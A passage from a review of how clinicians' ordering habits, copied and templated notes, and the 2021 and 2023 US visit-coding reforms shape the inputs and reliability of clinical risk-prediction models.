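| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse than the benchmark. For deaths, its AUROC is 0.89 and the benchmark's is 0.95, so it achieves 87 percent of the benchmark's improvement over chance (0.5). It also ranks 11 percent of pairs wrongly, more than twice the benchmark's 5 percent. The second comparison may be more relevant to a hospital that has to choose a few patients for closer watching.

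The two columns also differ in their patients, hospitals and amount of information. The benchmark used the first 24 hours of each stay, whereas the charges stopped at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed half an hour of care. Rajkomar and colleagues tuned their models to each of two hospitals and used more than 200,000 hours of computing to search for good designs. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues fitted one basic model per outcome for all 973 hospitals in less than a day. These differences favour the benchmark, but the charges model had the advantage of about 200 times as many cases to learn from. Its patients may also have been easier or harder to tell apart.

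Even a perfectly matched comparison of this kind would not show how much physiology adds, because the benchmark's full records contain orders, notes and diagnoses as well as measurements. The gap of 0.06 for deaths therefore does not measure the contribution of physiology. A cleaner design would fit three models to the same patients, using care-process inputs, physiological inputs and both. The billing database can supply only the first of these models because it holds no physiological measurements. Still, a model using the charges can reach an AUROC of 0.89 for deaths without any test results. A developer who reports a similar figure for a full-record model has not yet shown that it uses anything beyond what clinicians already suspected.

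Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues then looked at heart attacks alone, where 5.6 percent of patients died. They trained a model on heart-attack admissions from 2013 to 2017, and it did better than the general model on heart-attack admissions from 2018. Both models were tested on the same patients, so a different mix of illnesses cannot explain the gap. They attribute it to clinical actions meaning different things in different contexts. To take a hypothetical example, a heparin charge may be routine for one diagnosis and a sign of trouble for another. Once the diagnosis is fixed, departures from the usual treatment can give the model information about the individual patient.

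This is a plausible account of how a care-process model depends on the physician's diagnosis, but the experiment lacks a control. A specialised model built on heart rates and laboratory values might also beat a general one, because physiological measurements such as blood pressure can mean different things in different illnesses. The heart-attack group consisted of admissions in DRGs 280 to 285. Hospitals assign DRGs after the stay, so in practice nobody could use them to choose the specialised model on the first day. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call identifying such groups early a key challenge.

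They do see uses for models that learn from clinicians' actions. Administrators could use them to estimate how ill a hospital's current patients are and plan staffing. A hospital could also run such a model beside one that reads scans. If the physician's actions after a scan of the lung arteries imply low risk, but the scan-reading model finds signs of a clot, either the software or the physician is wrong, and the case deserves a second look.

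### Measurement patterns as inputs

Timing is useful partly because the same result can mean different things. A raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, may be expected in a patient with long-standing kidney disease but an emergency in someone whose value was normal yesterday. Pivovarov, Albers and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Mitigating Biases in EHR Laboratory Tests*, argue that researchers who use only the number lose a great deal of information about the test's context. Agniel and colleagues summarise Pivovarov's analysis of 70 laboratory tests in 14,000 patients, in which the interval between consecutive measurements added information beyond the result. They also cite a contrary finding by Dahlem that the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value. A physician may order a test within minutes of becoming worried, while a code often enters the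 record later, for billing, so their timing need not be equally predictive.

Developers of intensive-care models often build such patterns into the inputs deliberately. For 36 variables, including all laboratory values and blood pressures, *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) adds two numbers at each moment: the number of measurements so far and the time since the last one (−1 if there was none). *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (2023) uses a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which values staff measured and which the software filled in by carrying the last value forward. The stated reason is that stable patients receive less care and so have more gaps in their data.

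Two invented patients, both with a latest lactate of 2.1 at ten in the morning, show what these inputs add.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Times of measurement | 02:00 | 02:00, 07:00, 09:00, 09:30 |
| Latest value | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Number of measurements | 1 | 4 |
| Hours since the last one | 8 | 0.5 |
| Mask for 09:00 to 10:00 | 0 | 1 |

A model with only the latest value would treat these patients as identical. The extra rows tell it that someone is worried about the second patient. They also tie the model to the ward's rules on repeat testing, even if its developers describe all its inputs as physiological. (Models built on nurses' charting habits use the same idea.)

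Several studies support the assumption that these gaps follow illness. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia and whose anaesthetists had graded their general health. Patients in the fourth grade, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in the first, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select the sick, which is the inclusion problem described earlier. *Interpreting Missing Data Patterns in the ICU* (2019) used data from SPOTLIGHT, a multi-hospital study of prompt admission to intensive care, and identified 35 variables that significantly influenced what staff left unmeasured. During the covid pandemic, Tan, Getzen and colleagues (2023), in *Informative missingness*, treated missing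 laboratory results as possible evidence of both the course of a disease and clinicians' concerns.

None of this establishes how much a given model gains from information about which entries are missing. To measure that, developers need to fit the same model with and without this information. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) sets up such a comparison for infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. It adds indicators for missing entries to a model that fills every gap with a fixed value, and to models that estimate the missing values in more elaborate ways.

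Tests of this kind on larger health-record models need careful reading. *PatientWM* (2026) presents a "world model", which represents a patient's state and predicts how it develops as clinicians act. On seven outcomes in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, the full model reached an AUROC of 0.797. The AUROC was 0.607 without the input for clinicians' actions and 0.587 with laboratory values alone. These differences do not necessarily mean that actions supply most of the predictive power and physiology very little.

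The Brier scores are evidence against this conclusion. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and predicting 50 percent for every patient scores 0.25. The full model scored 0.076. The version without actions scored 0.202, the laboratory version 0.217, and the version without the patient's history 0.252, slightly worse than the constant guess. The reduced models probably did this badly for reasons beyond the missing information, such as a design that works poorly when a part is removed. Actions are also ambiguous, because treatments affect the patient's body as well as reflecting what a clinician thought. The experiment supports the design of *PatientWM* but cannot separate care process from physiology.

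### Outcomes that depend on using care

Intensive-care patients are under constant observation, and death is hard to overlook, but many other outcomes enter the record only if the patient seeks help. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) found that predictors of stroke included accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis. None of these is an obvious cause of stroke, but all of them show that the person went to a doctor and received a diagnosis or a procedure. Similarly, a stroke is recorded only if a person with symptoms decides to seek care and sees a clinician who orders the right test and makes the diagnosis.

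Suppose 1,000 people see doctors often and 1,000 rarely do, and 20 in each group have a stroke. Doctors diagnose 18 of the strokes in the first group and 12 in the second. A model trained on these diagnoses learns a risk of 1.8 percent for frequent visitors and 1.2 percent for the others, although the true risk is 2 percent for both. If a clinic then offers extra brain scans to people with high predicted risk, it will find more strokes among frequent visitors, and the next model will learn a larger difference. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors in the health system in this way.

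In such a case, as with the earlier label based on positive tests, a care-process signal looks powerful because it predicts whether the outcome is recorded. This objection applies much less to the association between orders and survival in Boston, because deaths are recorded in the Social Security file whether or not a doctor ordered a blood count.

### Why one dataset cannot separate the two

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) raises a mathematical objection to dividing predictive information between a test's result and the order for it. If the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, the values of untested patients cannot be recovered from the record, and many divisions fit the data equally well.

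Consider an invented hospital with 1,000 patients. Clinicians order lactate for 200 of them. Half of these have a high value, and 40 of those 100 die. The other half have a normal value, and 4 of them die. Among the 800 patients without a test, 68 die. Two very different explanations fit these numbers:

- Of the untested patients, 100 have high lactate and 700 have normal lactate, with the same risks as tested patients (40 and 4 percent). That gives 40 + 28 = 68 deaths. Once the value is known, the order adds nothing.
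- Of the untested patients, 400 have high lactate with a risk of 13 percent, and 400 have normal lactate with a risk of 4 percent. That gives 52 + 16 = 68 deaths. Among patients with high lactate, those with an order are three times as likely to die, so the order adds a great deal.

The database is identical in both cases. Data from ten million more patients under the same ordering habits would not distinguish them, but lactate tests in a random sample of the untested patients would. Filling the gaps with a placeholder such as 0 or −1 makes the problem worse, because the results column then also encodes whether the test was ordered. The paper extends the argument to biological invariance, roughly the assumption that the biology stays the same while care processes differ. The usual statistical test cannot show whether that assumption is true, regardless of its result.

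This limits how the comparisons in Boston can be interpreted but does not invalidate them, because they concern how well timing and results predict among patients who had the test. Where timing predicted better, the finding applies to two models at two hospitals in one period. It does not measure how much of a patient's risk is attributable to the care process.

These comparisons also do not show which predictions will fail when habits change. Neither Agniel and colleagues nor Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues ran a fixed model on records from before and after a known change in documentation. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that care processes differ between hospitals and recommend updating models that use them. The white-cell count illustrates how a prediction could fail. Of 100 patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., about 15 died within the study period. Suppose a hospital moves its routine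 blood tests to that hour, adding 300 stable patients, of whom 5 percent will die. About 30 of the 400 patients, or 7.5 percent, would then die, but the old model would still predict a 15 percent risk for each of them.

The strongest predictors are not necessarily the most likely to fail when practice changes. An order for arterial blood gases was associated with a much higher risk of death, but hospitals are unlikely to start ordering the test for everyone because it requires a needle in an artery. The association between a prostate-specific antigen test and better survival depends on doctors ordering the test routinely at check-ups. If new guidance limited it to men with symptoms, an order would become a sign of illness, and the association could reverse.

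## Text analyses of copied and templated notes

Models receive orders and test results as separate entries, but clinicians record much of what they know in written notes, and they type only a small part of those notes themselves. They copy the rest from earlier notes, import it from data fields such as the latest vital signs, or insert it with templates. These methods overlap because many templates contain links that import data. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* reports that the shared template for daily progress notes at two University of Washington hospitals automatically imported medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results.

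### Measured shares of copied and imported text

Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, measured how much text was typed, copied or imported at the University of California San Francisco Medical Center, where a new tool logged the origin of every character. They analysed 23,630 hospital progress notes that 460 clinicians wrote over eight months. In a typical note, 18 percent of the text was typed, 46 percent copied and 36 percent imported, according to the summary in *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes*. Medical Xpress' *Inpatient progress note content often cut and pasted* (2017) gives the typed share as 11.8 percent for residents (physicians in training), 14.1 percent for hospitalists and 16.2 percent for medical students. All three are below 18 percent, so the overall figure was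 presumably calculated differently.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covered far more notes but had no log of where the text came from. It analyzed all 104 million notes on adult patients at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, from 2015 to 2020. A program slid a ten-word window along each note and marked the words as duplicates if the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's record. Duplicates made up 50.1 percent of the 33 billion words. Slightly more than half of the duplicate text came from earlier text by the note's own author, and the rest came from text by someone else. The method misses paraphrases, and it may count a template that two clinicians share as copying between them.

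The duplicate share at Penn rose from 33.0 percent in 2015 to 54.2 percent in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the collection starts in January 2015 and a paragraph copied from a 2014 note would count as new. The hospitals also changed their inpatient record software during the period, which may have contributed. The start date should matter less in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, 2021), which compares each note only with the patient's previous one. In that study, outpatient progress notes at an academic centre in Oregon became 60 percent longer between 2009 and 2018, and their redundancy rose by 11 percentage points. By 2018, templates and copy-paste supplied 71 percent of the text.

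Sicker patients could account for some of this growth, since Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in longer records. But illness alone seems unlikely to have made the average clinic note 60 percent longer. The record probably changed without a matching change in patients, although neither study measured illness separately.

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurement of copied and templated text. Its program, TRACE, uses the Epic record system's logs of which templates and earlier notes supplied text to each new note. The logs don't show which characters came from which source, so TRACE finds the longest stretch of text that the note shares with a source, repeats the search in the text on either side, and accepts only matches of at least 50 characters. Where logs are missing, it treats a sentence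 or paragraph as templated if it appears in the notes of more than five patients, and as copied if it appears more than once for the same patient. TRACE then deletes templated text and all but the first occurrence of copied text.

In the notes of 1,000 random Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47.3 percent of all characters, mostly copied text. Two physicians reviewed samples of the templated text it had found and attributed at most 6.6 percent of the characters to the note's author. In MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database that lacks the logs Stanford has, TRACE removed only 12 percent, so the measured share depends partly on which logs are available. The share also varies by type of note. In MIMIC-III, *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) found redundancy of 0.12 percent in one type of nursing report and 97 to 98 percent in residents' admission notes, so a hospital-wide average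 is a poor guide to the text that a particular model receives.

### One template line in three kinds of model

Suppose a hospital's template adds "Review of systems: denies chest pain" to every note, below the typed history. A review of systems is a list of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. If a physician types "chest pain since this morning" in a patient's history but doesn't correct the template line, the note contradicts itself.

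A word-count model turns each note into a list of how often each word or phrase occurs. "Chest pain" occurs twice in the first note and once in the second. If, in past notes, 10 percent of patients with two mentions had a heart attack and 1 percent of those with one, the fitting procedure would arrive at roughly

z = −7.0 + 2.4 × (number of mentions), which the logistic formula converts into a risk.

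If the hospital then deletes the template line, each patient loses one mention. The predicted risk falls from 10 to 1 percent for the patient with chest pain, and from 1 to 0.09 percent for the other. The AUROC stays the same, but the model understates the risk about tenfold. An alert set at 5 percent would never go off. Some versions of the model divide each count by the length of the note, so a shorter template changes the value of every remaining word.

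A negation-detecting pipeline splits the note at its headings, finds medical terms and maps different wordings to one concept, so that "MI" and "heart attack" count as the same illness. If a word such as "denies" comes shortly before the term, the pipeline marks the concept as absent. It also needs a rule for notes that contain both positive and negative mentions of a concept. If it uses the last mention, it marks chest pain as absent for both patients and for every other patient in the training data. A model fitted to these entries cannot use chest pain as a predictor, because the entry never varies. When the hospital deletes the template line, the pipeline begins to identify chest pain correctly, but the old model still does not use it. If the pipeline instead marks a concept as present whenever any mention is positive, it is right about the first patient both before and after the change.

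A language model cuts the note into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers according to the surrounding tokens, so "pain" after "denies" gets different numbers from "pain" after "severe". A final layer converts the numbers for the whole note into a risk. After training, a line that appears in every note may have no effect on the predicted risk. To check this, developers have to compare the model's predictions for notes with and without the line, whereas with the word-count model they could read a single weight.

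| Template change | Word-count model | Pipeline in which the last mention wins | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the line | Every risk falls about tenfold | Chest pain becomes "present" for the first patient and "not mentioned" for the second | Little change if the model had learned to ignore the line |
| Moves the history below the review of systems | No change if it counts single words | Chest pain becomes "present" for the first patient | May change which sections the model reads |
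| Renames "Review of systems" to "Symptoms" | Every risk shifts if "symptoms" already had a weight | May file the line under the previous heading, such as family history, and ignore it | Probably a small change, but only a test can confirm it |

The order of sections affects which parts of a note a language model reads, because it can read only a limited number of tokens. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* raises this concern about a hospital-wide model by Jiang and colleagues that read 512 tokens of each note. Notes in the seizure study had a median of 1,019 tokens, and clinicians often put the treatment plan last, so a cut at 512 could remove the whole plan. The two models may count tokens differently, which would lessen the problem. If a new template moved the plan to the top, the model would read the plan and miss other text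 instead. This could affect its predictions, because some sections predict outcomes better than others, as *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length* found in MIMIC-III.

In this example, every note contains the template line. If only the emergency department used the template, the phrase would also indicate where the physician saw the patient. It would then be a care-process signal, like the hour of a blood test, and would no longer indicate the location once other departments adopted the template.

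### Experiments with redundant text

Copying can make one patient's phrases look like general medical language. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, showed this with 8,557 notes on 1,247 patients with kidney disease in New York. On average, 29 percent of the words in two notes on the same patient matched in sequence, compared with 2.9 percent for notes on different patients. They searched the notes for word pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict, using the score

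PMI = log [ P(both words together) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ].

The full set of notes produced 15,814 pairs, 36 percent of which came from three patients or fewer. When Cohen and colleagues kept only each patient's last note, they found 2,527 pairs, of which 1 percent came from three patients or fewer according to their tables, or 6 percent according to their text. One spurious pair, "Doe NP", came from a nurse practitioner's signature on a note that appeared five times.

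Cohen and colleagues then used newspaper articles so that they could control the amount of copying. Repeating every article exactly twice did not change the list of pairs. Randomly copying parts of the collection between one and five times added thousands of pairs, so the bias comes from uneven copying. Uneven copying also harmed a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. A model trained on 1,300 articles with uneven copying fitted unseen articles no better than one trained on 600 distinct articles.

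Cohen and colleagues' topic model fitted unseen medical notes best when they removed near-copies from the training set, which left 3,970 notes. It fitted them less well when trained on all the notes or on only each patient's last note. None of these tests involved predicting patient outcomes.

In *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) studied how redundant text affects predictions of patient outcomes. They trained neural networks for four prediction tasks on a public hospital database and removed redundant text by two methods. Removing it usually did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it significantly. Adding duplicate text to the notes given to already trained models turned some correct predictions into wrong ones.

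In the second experiment, Liu, Capurro and colleagues changed the record while keeping the patients and the model the same, which is close to the test this subject needs. But they designed it as an attack on the models, so it shows that duplicates can change a prediction but not how often ordinary copying does so.

Cahoon and colleagues trained one set of models on full notes and another on notes that TRACE had shortened. They turned the most recent 32,000 tokens of each patient's notes into numerical summaries and fitted a classifier to those summaries.

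| Outcome | AUROC, full notes | AUROC, shortened notes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth, Stanford | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-III | 0.712 | 0.708 |

All three differences are compatible with no effect. At the chosen alert thresholds, however, the classifiers trained on shortened notes identified more of the patients who were later readmitted but raised more false alarms. For bleeding, they identified fewer of the patients who bled and raised fewer false alarms.

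These results suggest that a model trained on shorter notes loses little. They don't show that a model trained on full notes would keep working if the hospital began to shorten its input, because each classifier was tested on the same kind of notes it was trained on. Hospitals have a financial reason to shorten the input. Cahoon and colleagues project net savings of $1.0 million to $13.6 million over three years at a large centre that runs one language-model query per visit. They also suggest that removing templates could protect models when documentation practices change, but they leave this for future work. Their experiment did not test it, because the test patients were a 15 percent sample from the same cohorts as the training patients.

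Large language models may be less sensitive to copied and templated text. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added redundant text to the records of 300 hospital stays and had language models summarize them. Even when copied notes or template filler made up half of the record, their main model's summaries stayed close to the originals in quality. Adding AI-written summaries of the same length made them slightly worse. These results may not apply to risk prediction, which is a different task from summarization.

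Removing too much text can also do serious damage. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) trained two clinical language models to classify patients as current smokers, past smokers, non-smokers or unknown. They used 398 notes for training and 104 for testing. They report performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

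The larger model, GatorTron, scored 0.648 on the original notes and 0.665 after Landi and colleagues removed repetition within notes and clinically irrelevant boilerplate, such as a statement that the physician had reviewed the record. When they removed every duplicate, the score fell to 0.437. The notes were then 96 percent shorter and probably no longer included the sentences about smoking.

The smaller model, ClinicalBERT, also did worse with all duplicates removed. Landi and colleagues report that removing only repetition and boilerplate improved its score by as much as 14 percent, from 0.529 to 0.604. However, another of their tables lists the starting score as 0.592, which would make the gain 2 percent. The large drop in GatorTron's score is therefore better evidence than the gain in ClinicalBERT's.

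### When repetition reflects continuing illness

The smoking experiment supports a broader defence of copied text. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* notes that a repeated statement may describe an ongoing condition. If a patient needs oxygen for ten days, "requires oxygen" belongs in all ten daily notes. A program that keeps only the first copy removes the evidence that the need continued. Steinkamp and colleagues also regard copying as a rational response to software that requires a new document for every encounter, because it keeps facts that are still true where other clinicians will see them.

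A physician can paste the same line about oxygen on day ten without checking the patient, so the number of mentions may not reflect how long the patient needed it. The number also depends on how many notes the hospital requires. Ten mentions could mean ten days on oxygen with one note a day, or five days with two. If the hospital disabled copying, physicians might mention oxygen less often even though patients needed it just as much.

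Cohen and colleagues tested whether repetition marks out medically important language and found that, for their word pairs, it did not. Of the 20 highest-scoring pairs in the full set of notes, 17 came from a single patient's chain of copied notes. This is good evidence against using raw repetition to learn general medical terms. Repetition could still help to predict an individual patient's risk, where the persistence of a problem may matter a great deal. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) addresses the related problem of separating repeated from new text when a model learns to make a series of decisions about mechanical ventilation.

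### Studies of template changes

Some hospitals have redesigned their templates and measured the effect on notes. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes how three NYU Langone hospitals in New York introduced standard templates for general medicine, having previously had none. The outcomes were note length and how many clinicians adopted the templates. *From Pen to Portal* compared urology clinic letters before and after a London hospital switched to Epic. The new letters were shorter, used templates more often, and scored an average of 17.8 on a 20-point checklist of letter quality, up from 14.6.

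None of these studies isolates a template revision as the cause of a model's failure. A text model trained on the old London letters would have received different wording after the switch, even for the same kinds of patient, but the study did not run a prediction model on the letters. The NYU Langone project measured notes and adoption. The experiments with duplicates changed a model's input artificially, without a real template revision.

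Logs like those TRACE uses would allow a direct test of how a template revision affects a model's predictions. Researchers could take notes from the month before the revision, replace the old template text with the new, and run the same fixed model on both versions. Because the patients would be identical, any difference in the predictions would come from the template. This test would miss changes in what clinicians type in response to the new template. To capture those, a hospital could introduce the new template on some wards first and compare the model's calibration there with its calibration on wards still using the old one.

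## Before-and-after studies of the 2021 and 2023 visit-coding reforms

Notes in the US grew long partly because physicians' fees for visits depended in part on how many questions and examination findings the notes contained. That link ended for office visits on January 1, 2021, and for hospital, emergency and most other visits on January 1, 2023. Because each change took effect nationwide on a known date, researchers can compare visit codes and notes from before and after it.

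### How the old rule counted a note

Medicare's *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* graded three components of a visit: history, examination and medical decision-making. In the history, the physician could record up to eight elements of the present illness, such as its location, severity and duration; answers about up to 14 body systems; and past illnesses, family illnesses and social facts such as smoking. A "detailed" history, the second-highest of four grades, required at least four elements of the illness (or the status of three chronic conditions), answers about two body systems and one past, family or social item.

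Examinations worked the same way. Six items from a standard list made an "expanded problem focused" examination, and twelve items from at least two body areas made a detailed one. The guidelines also let a physician who had asked about at least ten body systems write up only the relevant answers and add that all other systems were negative, so that statement, common in old notes, had a billing purpose.

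Two of the three components had to reach a given level for an established patient, and all three had to for a new patient.

### The 2021 and 2023 rules

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the visit codes, rewrote the office rules to reduce "note bloat" and paperwork. Under the AMA's *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Office or Other Outpatient* (2019), clinicians choose the visit level by either medical decision-making or total time on the day of the visit. They still take a history and examine the patient as medically appropriate, but the extent of either no longer affects the level. Total time includes work away from the patient, such as reviewing results and writing the note, so a clinician who codes by time can reach a higher level by spending longer on documentation.

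According to the American Medical Association's *CPT® E/M Overview*, the 2023 revisions extended this approach to hospital stays, consultations, nursing facilities, home visits and emergency departments. Time still doesn't count in emergency departments. The revisions also merged the codes for hospital observation, in which patients stay in hospital without a formal admission, into the codes for inpatient care.

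### One office visit under both rules

A hypothetical patient, already known to the practice, has diabetes and high blood pressure. Her home readings have been around 155/90 for a month, mostly in the mornings, and she has no chest pain. The physician records six examination items, notes that the diabetes is stable and raises the dose of her blood-pressure drug. The visit takes 22 minutes, including writing the note.

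| Part of the visit | Before 2021 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| History: three elements of the illness, one body system, no past, family or social item | Supports 99213 | No effect on the level |
| Examination: six items | Supports 99213 | No effect on the level |
| Decision-making: uncontrolled blood pressure, stable diabetes, a prescription change | Moderate, supports 99214 | Moderate, supports 99214 |
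| Time: 22 minutes | Counts only if counselling or coordinating care fills more than half the face-to-face time | Supports 99213, if the physician codes by time |
| Resulting code | 99213 | 99214, by decision-making |

Under the old rule, only the decision-making reached the higher level. Three short additions to the history would have supplied the second component: her readings rise when she misses a dose, she isn't breathless, and she has never smoked. *Evaluation and Management (E/M) Office Visits*, a slide presentation for the AMA (Hollmann, Jagmin and Levy, 2020), lists Medicare's 2018 rates as $74 for 99213 and $109 for 99214, so those additions would have been worth $35. Since 2021 the physician has been able to leave them out and still bill 99214.

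The reform can also lower a visit's code. For example, a physician might document a detailed history and a detailed examination for a patient with hay fever, then recommend an over-the-counter tablet. Before the reform, the history and examination supported 99214. Now the visit is coded 99213 based on decision-making, unless it takes at least 30 minutes. Because visits can move in both directions, the net change in codes may understate how many visits changed level.

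### Visit levels after January 2021

The largest study of the office reform used activity logs from the Epic record system. *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) covers 303,547 physicians and other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners, at 389 organizations from September 2020 to April 2021. It compares their visit levels, notes and time in the software before and after the change. The share of visits at level 3 fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share at level 4 rose by 1.1 points. The share at level 5 rose by 1.9 points, a relative increase of 23.8 percent because these visits had been uncommon. The journal article that followed gives slightly smaller shifts.

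These averages conceal large differences. In one specialty, the share of visits at one level rose by 12.3 points, while other specialties showed no change. A study of hand surgeons, *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery*, found a far larger shift in 34,593 visits, comparing March to June 2019 with the same months of 2021:

| Visit level | 2019 | 2021 |
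|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A possible reason, illustrated by the worked visit, is that a surgeon who examines one hand writes a short history and examination, which kept the code low under the old rules even when the decision was serious, such as whether to operate. Tassavor, Shah and Ungar (2021), in *Dermatology Resident Billing and the Impact of 2021 Evaluation and Management Coding*, found a smaller change at a dermatology clinic run by physicians in training, where level 4 codes rose 13 percent and level 2 codes fell 20 percent. They had only four months of codes from one clinic.

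Some of the rise might have happened anyway. According to Epic's *More new and existing patient visits coded at level of service four*, the share of level 4 visits among established patients had increased steadily since 2017, so a comparison of 2019 with 2021 includes two years of that trend. But a gradual trend or sicker patients are very unlikely to have raised level 4 from 8 to 50 percent of hand-surgery visits. The records almost certainly changed more than the patients' health did, although none of these studies measured illness independently of the codes.

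### Note length and documentation time

Notes didn't change when the coding did, at least at first. Apathy found no change in average note length, in the amount of text from any source (such as typing, templates or copying), or in average time spent in the record system. Billing is centralized, so an organization can teach its coders and clinicians the new rule by a fixed date, whereas notes depend on each clinician's templates and habits. In a post for Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one of the study's investigators suggested that clinicians may need more time to change writing styles they developed over years of practice.

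A physician writing in FPM (2022), a practice-management journal for family physicians, described this delay. Fearing audits, the physician kept notes largely the same for the first few months, then gradually trimmed them. One physician's account is weak evidence for a national trend. Apathy's data show that notes changed more slowly than codes, but they stop four months after the reform, so they cannot show how long the delay lasted.

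Some clinicians did shorten their notes within those four months. Shorter templates accounted for 55 to 64 percent of the net decrease in length, and among clinicians with long notes, less copying accounted for another 27 percent. This did little to reduce their workload, because the time savings came from typing less, and clinicians don't type template text.

The absence of a measurable saving is less surprising given how little CMS expected. According to the American Medical Association, CMS estimated in 2018 that physicians spent 4.2 minutes documenting an office visit and that more flexible rules would save 6.6 seconds of that time. The AMA expected its own reform to save more. In a survey of 407 family physicians that Megan Adamson presented alongside Apathy's results, 39 percent said the new rules had reduced their burden, and 68 percent of those reported spending less time on documentation.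 About a quarter of all respondents therefore reported a time saving, which is too few to show that the logs are wrong.

Note length and time spent in the EHR are also crude measures. Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) summarizes an AMA editorial, which argued that neither is a perfect proxy for burden and called for studies of note quality. Both measures can miss changes that matter for models. If physicians replaced lists of normal findings with explanations of their decisions, notes could stay the same length while their content changed completely.

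### What else changed at the same time

Medicare raised its payment values for office visits on the same day the new rule took effect, as the American College of Cardiology's *Coding Alert! New Changes for Office and Other Outpatient Services* (2020) announced. A change in coding between December 2020 and January 2021 could therefore reflect the looser rule, the higher payments or both. Training also influenced coding. At the University of Utah, billing staff lectured ear, nose and throat clinicians on the new rules in January 2021 and e-mailed them feedback in March and June, according to *Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics*.

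The pandemic affected both periods in Apathy's comparison, but not equally, since infections, vaccinations and patients' willingness to visit a clinic all changed between September and April. The pandemic is a larger problem for the hand-surgery study, which compares a period before covid with one during it. Patients who had put off treatment may have arrived with worse problems. Telehealth complicates the study of notes in particular, because a physician can examine less on a video call and so has less to write down.

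Studies with longer follow-up also span other changes that could affect coding. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2025) covers G2211, an add-on code that clinicians bill alongside an office visit, and later cohort studies link AI scribes to higher visit levels. Neither G2211 nor AI scribes can explain a jump in January 2021, but updates to record software might if an organization installed new templates or coding tools that month.

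A comparison group would rule out some of these alternative explanations. Emergency and hospital visits kept the old rule until 2023, so researchers could compare office codes with emergency codes during 2021 and 2022. This comparison would be imperfect, because covid affected emergency departments differently, but it would help separate the reform's effect from general trends in coding. None of the four studies of visit levels made this comparison.

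Results from 2021 are also a poor guide to the size of any effect in 2023. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes the 2023 reform as emergency medicine's first big change in documentation since 1995, and notes that earlier work in internal medicine found a shift towards higher codes. But the 2021 reform gave office clinicians two ways to reach a higher level, decision-making and time, while the 2023 reform gave emergency physicians only decision-making.

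### Consequences for prediction models

None of these studies tested a prediction model on data from before and after January 2021 or January 2023. But the shifts they measured suggest how a fixed model could fail, depending on where it uses the visit code or the note.

Many developers would treat a high visit level as a sign of severe illness. Suppose that in 2019, 10 percent of hand-surgery patients with a level 4 visit later entered hospital, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, 78 had level 4 visits, so about 26 patients in total would be admitted. In 2021, 505 of the same patients would have level 4 visits. A model that kept the old risks would predict about 60 admissions, although there would still be only about 26. If the patients who moved up to level 4 had the same 2 percent risk as the others, the true risk at level 4 would fall from 10 percent to 3.2 percent.

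In a specialty whose coding barely changed, the same model might lose almost no accuracy. Once developers refit the model, the new visit level could be a better predictor than the old one, because it depends on the patient's problems and the risks of treatment instead of the number of body systems in the note. A model that used observation codes as inputs would receive none after 2022, although hospitals continued to observe patients.

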